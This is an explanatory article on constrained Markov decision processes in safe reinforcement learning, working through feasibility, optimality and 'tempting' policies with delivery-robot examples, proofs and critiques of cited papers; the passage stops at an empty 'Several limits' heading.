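# Feasibility, optimality and temptation in constrained Markov decision processes

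## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts step by step, earns reward, and must keep a separately measured cost under a limit. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference for the constrained version. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes CMDPs as the prevalent model in safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that could do damage.

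A typical example is a self-driving car that earns reward for reaching its destination quickly, under the constraint that it must not hit anything. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and formally defines feasibility, optimality and temptation for such problems. The definitions sort ways of behaving by whether their cost over time stays within the limit and by how much reward they earn.

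### States, actions, reward and cost

An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A reward function r assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A starting distribution μ₀ gives the probability of beginning in each state.

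The constrained version adds a cost function c, which assigns a second, non-negative number to each step, and a cost limit κ (kappa).

A delivery robot is at a depot with a parcel and can take one of three roads. It earns more points the sooner the parcel arrives, and it incurs a cost of 1 each time it passes within half a metre of a pedestrian. The canal path is long and empty, and main street is short and crowded.

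| Road | Expected reward | Expected cost (close passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 4 | 0 |
| Side street | 8 | 2 |
| Main street | 10 | 6 |

The cost limit is 3. This model reduces the journey to a single choice at step 0, after which the robot stays in a state called "delivered" and receives no reward and incurs no cost. A realistic model would have a state for every position of the robot and of the people around it, and a decision at every corner.

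A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while other policies leave something to chance. Each policy has a reward return and a cost return, the expected discounted sums of what it collects from the starting distribution onwards:

V_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

V_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

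The task is then to maximise V_r(π) over all policies, subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ.

The limit applies to an expectation, so some journeys can have more than three close passes as long as others have fewer. It also applies to discounted cost. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a cost return of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, so a limit of 10 would correspond to a steady cost of 0.1 per step. Discounting doesn't affect the robot example because the robot's only decision comes at step 0, where the discount is 1.

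### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

Seen as functions of the action probabilities, both returns are awkward. What the agent does now changes where it will be later, so the probabilities multiply along the way. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

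x(s,a) = (1−γ) × the sum over all steps t of γ^t × Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1−γ makes these frequencies add up to 1. Multiplied by 1−γ, the reward return is the sum of x(s,a)·r(s,a) over all pairs, and the cost return is the same sum with c in place of r. Both sums are linear in x, so doubling the frequency of a costly action doubles its contribution to the total.

Not every table of frequencies is possible, since an agent cannot leave a state more often than it arrives there. For every state s, the frequencies have to satisfy a balance equation:

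sum over a of x(s,a) = (1−γ)μ₀(s) + γ × the sum over all s′, a′ of x(s′,a′)·P(s|s′,a′)

The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side counts the starts in s plus the arrivals there. Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations corresponds to a policy that takes each action in proportion to its frequency in the current state: π(a|s) = x(s,a) / (sum over a′ of x(s,a′)).

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, contains a short proof that this covers even policies that remember everything that has happened so far. Given such a policy, we can compute its frequencies and use the formula above to build a memoryless policy from them. The balance equations have only one solution once the action probabilities are fixed, so the two policies visit every state-action pair equally often and have equal returns, which means that memory gives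 no advantage here. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) has the corresponding result for a much wider class of state spaces, including continuous ones.

With finitely many states and actions, the problem is to maximise a linear function of x subject to linear equations and inequalities, which is a linear programme. Altman worked out this approach for processes whose transition probabilities are known. Standard software quickly solves linear programmes of moderate size.

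With γ = 0.9, the robot's three frequencies at the depot add up to 0.1, because it is there only at step 0. They are x₁ for the canal path, x₂ for the side street and x₃ for main street. The robot's programme maximises 4x₁ + 8x₂ + 10x₃ subject to 2x₂ + 6x₃ ≤ 0.1 × 3. Its solution is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.075, x₃ = 0.025. Dividing these frequencies by 0.1 gives a probability of 0.75 for the side street and 0.25 for main street. The reward return is 8.5 and the cost return is 3.

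The factor 1−γ on the limit is easy to omit. Kushwaha and colleagues include it in their definition of the frequencies but then compare the summed cost with the unscaled limit. For the robot, the constraint would then be 2x₂ + 6x₃ ≤ 3, which every choice of road satisfies. The programme would send every parcel down main street, at twice the permitted cost.

The solution involves a little randomness, even though there is only one constraint. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, if a problem with M constraints has any solution, it has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy does. With one constraint, the agent therefore needs to randomise only between two actions in a single state.

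Some designers prefer to avoid randomness because they have to explain afterwards why the machine acted as it did. Avoiding it reduces the reward and increases computing time. Szepesvári, following the mathematician Eugene Feinberg, shows that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. The proof turns the problem of finding a round trip that visits every node of a network exactly once into a question about deterministic policies.

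### Mixture policies and the reward-cost plane

An agent can also randomize by using a mixed policy, or mixture policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a probability distribution over finitely many ordinary policies. The agent draws one of them before its first action and follows it for the whole episode (one run from start to finish). The mixture's returns are the weighted averages of the returns of its component policies. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) also uses mixed policies and extends the averaging to other expected quantities, such as how often the agent visits each state.

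Averaging the action probabilities in each state is different from mixing policies, and the resulting returns need not be the average of the original policies' returns. Suppose a robot meets two crossings, and one policy turns left at both while another turns right at both. A half-and-half mixture follows one of these policies for the whole journey, so it never combines a left with a right. A robot that tosses a coin at each crossing combines them on half of its journeys, and may reach streets that neither original policy visits. The three-road example has only one decision, so both methods give the same result there.

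Liu and colleagues plot each policy as a point, with its reward return on the horizontal axis and its cost return on the vertical. The robot's three roads lie at (4, 0), (8, 2) and (10, 6). A mixture's returns are weighted averages of the returns of the policies it mixes, so the mixtures of the three roads fill the triangle between these points. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the achievable returns in any finite problem form a convex polytope, which in two dimensions is a polygon without dents, and that deterministic policies suffice to reach its corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes that the same geometry holds for agents judged on their long-run average instead of a discounted sum.

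In this reward-cost plane, the robot's cost limit is a horizontal line at height 3. Policies on or below the line satisfy the limit, and the constrained optimum is the point furthest to the right among them. That point is (8.5, 3), where the line crosses the edge between the side street and main street, which matches the linear programme's solution. Changing κ moves the line up or down but doesn't change the polygon.

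### Why keep the cost apart from the reward?

A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward and let the agent maximise the difference. One problem is that this makes the robot harder to monitor. Deducting one point per close pass gives the canal path a score of 4 − 0 = 4 and main street a score of 10 − 6 = 4. An operator who sees only the combined score cannot tell a robot that never comes near anyone from one that passes close to six people on an average trip, but an operator who sees the two returns separately can.

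Keeping the quantities separate also makes the requirement easier to change. If the town lowers the limit from 3 to 1, the designer changes only that number and leaves the reward as it is. The solution becomes an even split between the canal path and the side street, with a reward return of 6. In their notation, Liu and colleagues treat κ as part of the problem, not the process, so one process gives rise to a family of problems.

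With a combined reward, the designer would have to find a new weight for the cost, and *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a robotics paper, states that there is no systematic procedure for tuning such weights. In an experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal and lost points for touching lava, with penalty weights that ranged from 0 to 1. Even the smallest weight above zero, 0.01, reduced lava visits almost to their minimum, so adjusting the weight gave little gradual control over the lava rate. The learning method was partly responsible, because control became gradual when the experimenters applied the weights at a later stage, to the algorithm's estimates of how much better than average each outcome was.

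Many researchers still prefer a single reward, and they have good reasons. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put this view forward as the reward hypothesis, that we can express whatever we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of one number. Such a problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the same policy is best from every starting point. Szepesvári gives a two-state example in which a single constraint removes both properties. The best policy stays in the left-hand state with probability 0.75 if the agent starts there 80% of the time, and with probability 1 if it always starts there.

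Constrained methods also rely on single-reward ones. The algorithm of Miryoosefi and colleagues repeatedly calls an ordinary reinforcement learner, each time with a different weighted sum as its reward. Szepesvári concludes that combining the rewards is not enough to solve a constrained problem, but still recommends that researchers prioritize understanding the simpler, single-reward case.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions on a person's preferences under which a single reward is enough, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis outright. The conditions include the standard axioms of expected utility theory. One of these, Independence, requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

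A cost limit breaks this axiom. With a limit of 3, the robot's designer prefers the side street to main street, because main street exceeds the limit. Suppose a coin toss now decides each morning whether the robot takes the canal path instead. The side-street plan becomes (6, 1) in the reward-cost plane and the main-street plan becomes (7, 3). Both respect the limit, so the designer now prefers the main-street plan. No single reward can reproduce this reversal, because the coin toss averages each plan's expected reward with that of the same canal path, which preserves their order. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related argument about an animal foraging within a risk budget. Its best policy may be to forage half the time, whereas every single-reward objective has a deterministic optimal policy.

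Someone who favors a single reward could argue that the reversal shows a flaw in the constraint. A close pass frightens a pedestrian just as much whether or not the robot took the canal path the day before, so it seems strange that taking the canal path should make main street acceptable. If the limit is only a proxy for that harm, the objection seems right, and a penalty for each close pass would express the designer's purpose better.

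Such a weighting, however, assumes that reward can be traded against the constrained quantity at some rate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can encode only goals that are comparable and measurable on a common scale. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies goals without a common scale. It drops the axiom of continuity (roughly, that a small enough risk of a bad outcome can always be worth taking) and arrives at rewards in ranked order, where the second matters only between policies that tie on the first. Unlike optimal policies in constrained problems, optimal policies under ranked rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have under a single reward.

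Such a ranking would always keep the robot on the canal path, since no other road has a cost of zero. A town that permits three close passes per delivery has set a limit, and a constrained process represents that limit directly, without putting a penalty on each pass or making it an absolute priority to avoid them.

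## What do feasibility, optimality and temptation mean?

A designer who has set a cost limit needs to know which policies stay within it, which of those gets the most reward, and whether any policy that exceeds the limit would get more. Liu and colleagues define feasibility, optimality and temptation to answer these questions in turn. Their paper appeared online in May 2022 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023.

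### The three definitions

The definitions apply within Π, the set of policies under consideration. Π could contain all policies, or only those that a particular neural network can represent.

A policy π in Π is feasible if its cost return is at most the cost limit:

V_c(π) ≤ κ

A policy π* is optimal if it is feasible and no feasible policy has a higher reward return:

V_c(π*) ≤ κ, and V_r(π*) ≥ V_r(π) for every feasible π

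A policy π in Π is tempting if its reward return is strictly higher than that of an optimal policy:

V_r(π) > V_r(π*)

A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy. Several policies can be optimal, but they all have the same reward return, so we can choose any of them as π*.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy is optimal if it has the highest reward return of all policies. In a constrained problem, this reward-maximising policy may break the limit.

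The first two definitions are standard in constrained optimisation, and learning algorithms use both. *CSPO* (2026) describes an update that underlies several families of these algorithms. At each step, the update selects the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward among those whose estimated cost returns stay within every limit.

The third definition was new: Liu and colleagues remark that temptation occurs naturally in many constrained problems, but that they had found no formal description of it in the literature. Earlier authors knew of the phenomenon. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, by Szepesvári, gives a two-state example in which the only reward-maximising policy moves from the left-hand state to the right-hand one, and the constraint rules this policy out if the agent starts on the left. Liu and colleagues' terminology would call this policy tempting.

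The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) repeats the three definitions almost word for word. Four of its seven authors also wrote the original paper, so this isn't independent adoption. The survey discounts rewards but not costs, perhaps by oversight, and the difference can change which policies are feasible. Without discounting, if an agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step, its total cost grows forever and eventually exceeds any limit.

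Some papers use "feasible" differently, to describe states. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calls a state safe if it satisfies the constraints now, but includes it in a policy's feasible set only if the policy keeps satisfying them from there on. A car approaching a wall too fast to stop is still in a safe state, but that state is outside the feasible set.

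The paper then calls a policy feasible if its feasible set contains at least one state. This is stricter than a cost limit because a single violation excludes a state, whereas a robot with a limit of 3 may occasionally pass close to a pedestrian. It is also looser, because the agent might never start from that state. The definition by Liu and colleagues instead averages over the distribution of states in which the agent actually starts.

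"Tempting" can also mislead, because it suggests an agent that feels drawn to something. The definition mentions only reward returns, and a policy can be tempting even if no learning algorithm would find it. In one of the simulated tasks that Liu and colleagues use, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses them or exceeds a speed limit, and the tempting policies go too fast. In another, the robot earns reward for running in a circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle, so the tempting policies leave the region. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes temptation in terms of policies and their expected returns, although *FAWAC* (2024) applies the term to datasets as well, meaning those that consist mostly of high-reward runs that break the limit.

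### Why every tempting policy breaks the limit

Every tempting policy violates the cost constraint, even though the definition of a tempting policy doesn't mention cost. Suppose a tempting policy π were feasible. Then V_r(π*) ≥ V_r(π), because π* is optimal. But V_r(π) > V_r(π*), because π is tempting. This is a contradiction, so π is not feasible, and V_c(π) > κ.

Liu and colleagues state this as their first lemma and prove it by a slightly longer route. Apart from the definitions, the proof needs only the existence of an optimal policy and the fact that a number cannot be both greater than another and no greater than it, so it does not depend on the Markov property, discounting, expected values or randomisation. By the same reasoning, if you rate laptops on a single scale, any laptop you rate above the best one you can afford must be over your budget.

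The lemma therefore implies nothing about how agents behave while they learn. Liu and colleagues also describe tempting policies as one of the major challenges of safe reinforcement learning, because an agent trying to increase its reward may move towards them. Supporting that claim requires evidence about how learning algorithms behave.

### An example with three roads

Suppose the delivery robot starts work in a second town, where the fastest route runs through a crowd. It again chooses one road per delivery and incurs a cost of 1 for each close pass. The cost limit in this town is 4.

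| Road | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow road | 2 | 0 |
| Main road | 6 | 2 |
| Short cut | 10 | 10 |

If the robot takes these roads with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its returns are:

V_r(π) = 2p₁ + 6p₂ + 10p₃

V_c(π) = 2p₂ + 10p₃

The optimal policy takes the short cut a quarter of the time and the main road otherwise. Its reward return is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7, and its cost return is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. The cost return equals the limit, because a policy below the limit could earn more reward by taking the short cut more often.

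To check that no feasible policy earns more, we can compare each road's reward with 5 plus half its cost. This sum is 5 for the slow road, 6 for the main road and 10 for the short cut, so no road's reward exceeds it. The same must be true of any average of the roads:

V_r(π) ≤ 5 + V_c(π)/2

A feasible policy has a cost return of at most 4, so it can earn at most 5 + 2 = 7. To earn exactly 7, it has to avoid the slow road and have a cost return of exactly 4. Only one policy does both, so the optimal policy is unique.

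The table shows how the definitions classify six of the robot's policies.

| Policy | Reward return | Cost return | Feasible? | Tempting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the slow road | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always the main road | 6 | 2 | Yes | No |
| ¾ main road, ¼ short cut | 7 | 4 | Yes (optimal) | No |
| ½ slow road, ½ short cut | 6 | 5 | No | No |
| ½ main road, ½ short cut | 8 | 6 | No | Yes |
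| Always the short cut | 10 | 10 | No | Yes |

The fourth policy shows that an infeasible policy isn't always tempting, so the converse of the lemma is false. Taking the slow road half the time and the short cut the other half breaks the limit but earns only 6, less than the optimal policy. The robot could earn the same 6 at a cost of 2 by always taking the main road. Other mixtures of the slow road and the short cut are also wasteful. They are infeasible if they use the short cut more than 40% of the time, but tempting only if they use it more than 62.5% of the time.

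An operator can sometimes tell from the reward alone that a policy breaks the limit. Suppose the operator knows that the optimal reward return is 7. If a robot's reward return is 8, the lemma implies that its policy breaks the limit, even if nobody has counted the close passes. If its reward return is 6, its cost return could be 2 or 5, and the operator has to measure the cost to find out which.

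### How temptation depends on the limit

As the limit in the three-road example rises, the highest reward return that a feasible policy can achieve rises with it:

| Cost limit κ | Optimal policy | Optimal reward return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Mixes the slow road and the main road | 2 + 2κ |
| 2 to 10 | Mixes the main road and the short cut | 5 + κ/2 |
| 10 or more | Always takes the short cut | 10 |

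With a limit of 0, the robot must always take the slow road. Both other roads earn more, so every other policy is tempting. Raising the limit makes more policies feasible and fewer policies tempting. At a limit of 10, the short cut becomes feasible. No policy can earn more than its reward of 10, so no tempting policies remain.

Changing the cost limit can therefore change a policy's classification without changing its returns. A policy that takes the main road half the time and the short cut half the time has a reward return of 8 and a cost return of 6. It is tempting when the limit is 4 and optimal when the limit is 6. When the limit is 8, it is feasible but no longer optimal, because the robot can then earn a reward return of 9.

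If a reward-maximising policy exists, a problem with feasible policies is tempting exactly when no reward-maximising policy is feasible. If one of them is feasible, it is optimal, and no policy earns more reward. If none of them is feasible, they all earn more than the optimal policy, so they are all tempting. Temptation disappears once the cost limit reaches the lowest cost return among the reward-maximising policies, which is 10 for the robot.

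When costs are bounded, a high enough limit κ always removes temptation, but a low limit doesn't always create it. Liu and colleagues are therefore only half right when they write that one can always change whether a problem is tempting by tuning κ. If the short cut were empty, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, it would be both the best road and the safest one. It would be feasible under every limit from 0 upwards, so the problem would never be tempting.

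### Problems without an optimal policy

The definition of temptation compares each policy with an optimal one, so it doesn't apply when there is no optimal policy. This happens, for example, when no policy is feasible. Suppose roadworks close the slow road and the town lowers its limit to 1. The main road, now the safest choice, has a cost of 2, so every policy breaks the limit. The short cut still has the highest reward and still exceeds the limit, but it isn't a tempting policy by the definition, and the problem is neither tempting nor non-tempting. Liu and colleagues avoid this case by considering only solvable problems, meaning those with at least one feasible policy.

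A designer has to check for feasible policies separately. With a single limit and known transition probabilities, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a simple test, which is to ignore the reward, find the lowest cost return any policy can achieve, and compare it with κ. Finding this minimum is an ordinary single-objective problem that a computer can solve quickly. For the robot, the lowest cost return is 2, which is above the limit of 1, so no policy is feasible.

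Checking feasibility is harder with several cost limits, because a policy that keeps one cost low may let another rise. If all the costs have the same discount factor, a linear programme in the occupancy measure can usually determine efficiently whether a feasible policy exists, although numerical difficulties are possible. If the discount factors differ, the problem can be much harder. Szepesvári cites a result by Feinberg that checking feasibility is NP-hard for problems with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with its own discount factor.

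There can also be no optimal policy even when feasible policies exist. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that this cannot happen in a broad class of problems, including all finite ones, if every policy is available. But many neural networks produce policies that give every action a positive probability. If Π contains only such policies, the robot always has some chance of taking the slow road. Its reward return can get arbitrarily close to 7 without breaking the limit of 4, but it can never reach 7. For every feasible policy, another feasible policy earns slightly more, so none is optimal.

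We can easily repair this gap by comparing a policy's reward return with the smallest number that no feasible policy's reward return exceeds, instead of with π*'s. Here that number is 7, so a policy is tempting if it earns more than 7. Tempting policies are still infeasible, because no feasible policy earns more than 7. The repair doesn't help when there are no feasible policies.

### Ties between safe and unsafe policies

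Liu and colleagues leave non-tempting problems aside, arguing that these reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer can drop the constraint and maximise the reward, and "the safety requirement would be automatically satisfied". Xu and colleagues make the same claim in their survey.

Ties are an exception. Suppose we set the limit at 10 for the original three roads and add a fourth road past a school, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 20. Always taking the short cut is feasible and has the highest possible reward return, so it is optimal. Always taking the school road has the same reward return, but it isn't tempting because a tempting policy must have a strictly higher return than the optimal one. The problem therefore has no tempting policies.

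An algorithm that uses only the reward cannot distinguish these two roads, so it might settle on the short cut, the school road or any mixture of them. If it takes the school road with probability q, its cost return is 10 + 10q, which exceeds the limit for every q above zero. Maximising the reward alone could therefore produce either an optimal policy or one with twice the permitted cost.

The reduction works only if every reward-maximising policy is feasible. If only some are, the algorithm can choose the reward-maximising policy with the lowest cost return, but then it needs the cost signal after all. A better definition of temptation would cover any infeasible policy that earns at least as much reward as the optimal one, including the school road. Just changing "higher" to "at least as high" in the current definition would make the optimal policy itself tempting.

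Some rewards easily produce exact ties. If a robot's only reward is one point for each parcel it delivers by noon, all sufficiently fast routes earn the same. Near-ties are also a problem, because learning algorithms usually find only approximately the best policy. If the school road earned 9.99, the short cut would be the only reward-maximising policy, and the reduction would be correct in theory. But an algorithm that stopped within 0.01 of the highest reward return could still choose the school road.

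### How high a limit rules out temptation?

A designer may want to know that a problem is non-tempting without solving it. Liu and colleagues suggest a shortcut in an appendix. They write that if κ is greater than the largest cost the agent can incur in a single step, then all policies satisfy the constraint and none can be tempting.

A limit on a discounted sum of costs can rule out some policies even if it is greater than the largest single-step cost, because costs accumulate. Suppose a robot decides at every step whether to drive fast, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slowly, which has a reward and cost of 0. With γ = 0.9, always driving fast gives a reward return and a cost return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 each. The two returns are equal for every policy in this problem, so if the cost limit is 2, a feasible policy has a reward return of at most 2. Always driving fast is tempting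 because it violates the limit and has a higher reward return than any feasible policy.

The highest possible cost return is C_m/(1−γ), where C_m is the largest single-step cost and the agent incurs it at every step. Every policy is therefore feasible if the limit is at least this high. In the driving example the maximum is 10, and any lower limit leaves the problem tempting. Liu and colleagues use the same bound elsewhere in the paper, in a proof about disturbed observations, so the appendix is inconsistent with their own mathematics.

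A smaller limit is enough in some problems. The robot choosing among the three original roads incurs a cost only once, so a limit of 10 removes temptation, whereas the general formula with γ = 0.9 gives 100. The single-step condition would also be correct for another kind of constraint that Xu and colleagues describe, which requires the cost of each step to stay below the limit.

### Safety during training

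Even in a non-tempting problem without ties, an agent may need the cost signal while it learns. Xu and colleagues distinguish safe deployment, which requires only the final policy to respect the limit, from safe exploration, which requires every policy the agent uses during learning to respect it. Liu and colleagues claim that the cost signal is unnecessary for safe deployment, but they don't extend this claim to safe exploration.

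The restriction matters when some low-reward policies are dangerous. If the limit stays at 10 but a road through a street market, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 40, replaces the school road, the short cut becomes the only reward-maximising choice. Its cost of 10 is within the limit, so the problem is non-tempting and has no ties. But an agent that starts by choosing among the four roads at random has an expected cost of (0 + 2 + 10 + 40)/4 = 13, which exceeds the limit.

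An agent that learned only from reward would eventually avoid the market. Until then, the market would look slightly better than the slow road, which earns only 2, so the agent would have more reason to give up the completely safe road than the dangerous one.

The designer also has to establish that the problem is non-tempting. If the limit is at least C_m/(1−γ), it is, because no policy can exceed the limit. Otherwise, the designer has to find the reward-maximising policies and measure their costs.

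## Why does the optimal policy use up its whole cost limit?

The robot in the second town has a cost limit of 4, and its optimal policy has a cost return of exactly 4. Liu and colleagues prove in their second lemma that the optimal policy of every tempting problem has a cost return of exactly κ if the agent can mix policies. An agent with some of its limit left over could earn more reward by occasionally following a tempting policy, without exceeding the limit.

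### The proof

Suppose an optimal policy π* had a cost return below κ. Because the problem is tempting, some policy π′ earns more reward than π*, and by the first lemma its cost return is above κ. Let the agent follow π′ with probability α and π* with probability 1 − α, and call this mixture π_α. Its returns are weighted averages:

V_r(π_α) = (1−α)V_r(π*) + αV_r(π′)

V_c(π_α) = (1−α)V_c(π*) + αV_c(π′)

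As α goes from 0 to 1, the cost return rises in a straight line from a value below κ to a value above it. It equals κ when

α = (κ − V_c(π*)) / (V_c(π′) − V_c(π*))

The numerator is the unused part of the limit, and the denominator is the extra cost of the tempting policy. Both are positive and the numerator is smaller, so α lies strictly between 0 and 1. With this α, the mixture is feasible and earns α(V_r(π′) − V_r(π*)) more than π*. But no feasible policy can earn more than an optimal one, so π* must use its whole limit.

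For example, if the robot always takes the main road, which has a reward of 6 and a cost of 2, it leaves 2 of the limit unused. The short cut has a reward of 10 and a cost 8 higher than the main road's, so the robot can take it a fraction α = 2/8 = 0.25 of the time without exceeding the limit. This adds 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 1 to the reward return. The resulting policy is optimal, with a reward return of 7 and a cost return of 4.

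The lemma doesn't imply that using up the limit makes a policy good. A robot that takes the slow road 60% of the time and the short cut 40% of the time also has a cost return of 4, but it earns only 5.2. The optimal policy also has no margin for error, which matters when the robot's sensors are slightly wrong.

### Mixing without memory

The policies in Π choose actions from the current state alone. In an episode with several decisions, an agent that follows a mixture policy also has to remember which policy it drew at the start. Liu and colleagues therefore enlarge the policy class to include augmented policies, which depend on both the state and an indicator that is 0 or 1. In the proof, a coin toss with probability α sets the indicator before the first step, and the indicator stays the same throughout the episode.

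Their proof has a small gap. The optimal policy in the enlarged class may already use the indicator, in which case the new mixture requires storing both the old indicator and the new coin toss. A single two-valued indicator can't store both. In a later remark they let the indicator take the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves enough room for both.

In a finite problem, the enlargement is unnecessary if Π contains all stationary policies, meaning those that choose actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone. The balance equations for occupancy measures are linear, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The average therefore belongs to a stationary policy. If x*(s) and x′(s) are the discounted frequencies with which π* and π′ visit state s, that policy is

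π̄(a|s) = [(1−α)x*(s)π*(a|s) + αx′(s)π′(a|s)] / [(1−α)x*(s) + αx′(s)]

in every state that at least one of them visits. In each state, this formula gives more weight to the policy that goes there more often. Take the robot that turns left at two crossings or right at both. At the first crossing the two policies count equally, so the robot tosses a coin. At the crossing that follows a left turn, only the left-turning policy ever arrives, so the robot turns left again. It doesn't need to remember the toss because its position already reveals the outcome.

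*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this convexity to prove the result directly for stationary policies. In a finite discounted problem with at least one feasible policy, if no reward-maximising policy is feasible, every optimal policy has a cost return equal to the limit. The absence of a feasible reward-maximising policy is equivalent to temptation in a finite problem. The proof averages the occupancy measures of π* and a reward-maximising policy. One line in the main text has a cost where a reward should be, but the appendix has the correct version.

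The abstract gives a looser version, that the optimal policy lies on the boundary whenever the constraint is active at optimality. An active constraint is normally one that holds with equality, so this version is true by definition. The theorem is informative because its condition concerns only the reward-maximising policies, which a designer can look for without first solving the constrained problem.

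### Where the result fails

Suppose the robot's operator forbids randomness, so the robot must choose one road and keep to it. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) motivates this restriction with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Only the slow road and the main road are feasible under a limit of 4, so the main road is optimal, with a cost of 2. The problem is still tempting, because the short cut earns more and breaks the limit, but the optimal policy uses only half of the limit.

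This failure disappears in some problems with continuous states. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study processes in which no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. They show that for every policy in such a discounted process, with bounded rewards and costs, some deterministic policy has the same returns. For example, if the robot can use each parcel's exact weight, and weight has no effect on reward or cost, it can take the short cut whenever the parcel is among the lightest quarter. This rule needs no coin toss, and its returns are again 7 and 4.

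Randomness within each state isn't always enough either. Liu and colleagues argue that we can often find the optimal policy on the boundary without enlarging the policy class, because in most environments the returns of the original policies form a connected set. This means that if some policies cost less than κ and others cost more, some policy costs exactly κ. But a policy that costs exactly κ may earn less reward than one that costs less.

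Here is an example. The robot reaches the main road by going straight on at two forks, and the short cut by turning at both. If it turns at only one, it gets lost in a housing estate, where it passes 6 people and delivers too late to earn anything. The forks look identical to its camera and it has no memory, so it must turn with the same probability q at each. Leaving discounting aside, its returns are

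V_r = 6(1−q)² + 10q²

V_c = 2(1−q)² + 12q(1−q) + 10q² = 2 + 8q

As q goes from 0 to 1, the returns form a continuous curve from (6, 2) to (10, 10), so the set is connected. A cost limit of 4 restricts q to at most 0.25. The reward return falls from 6 to 4 as q rises from 0 to 0.25, because the robot gets lost more often. The best feasible policy is therefore never to turn, at a cost of 2. The problem is still tempting, since always turning gives a reward return of 10.

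The result holds again if the robot can make one random choice and remember it. If it decides before it leaves whether to turn at both forks or at neither, and chooses to turn a quarter of the time, it earns 7 at a cost of 4. The proof requires the straight line between the optimal policy's point and a tempting policy's point to lie inside the set of achievable returns. This is guaranteed if the set is convex. If the set is only connected, some path inside it joins the two points, but the path may not be straight, and here it bends through much lower rewards.

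*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) describes the general geometry behind this example. When an agent can tell all states apart, its possible occupancy measures form a polytope. When some states look alike, the occupancy measures must also satisfy polynomial constraints, which can restrict them to a curved, non-convex subset of the polytope. The squares of q in the robot's returns come from these constraints.

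Policies represented by neural networks are also a restricted class. Fan and colleagues show that the boundary result still holds if the best feasible policy in the class earns as much as the best feasible stationary policy. They also state that without such a condition, the best policy a network can represent need not lie on the boundary. The robot at the forks doesn't meet this condition, because it earns 6 while a robot that always knew its position could earn 7.

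Under a stricter kind of limit, the optimal policy can leave part of the limit unused for a different reason. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every possible history, instead of only at the start. Suppose the robot incurs its costs on the road itself, and its expected future cost may never exceed 4. It expects 10 close passes once it has turned into the short cut, so it may never go there. The main road is optimal again and leaves half of the limit unused. The robot can't use up the rest by tossing a coin to choose between the two roads, because the limit also applies after the toss.

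Under this stricter limit, a policy with memory can also do better than any stationary policy. In an example by Gan and Mandal, a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state, where the agent can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The first starting state allows no future cost, while the second allows a cost of 1. A stationary policy must act the same way in the third state wherever the process started, so it has to refuse the reward every time. A policy with memory can accept the reward when the process started in the second state, and earn γ/2 on average.

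### Several limits

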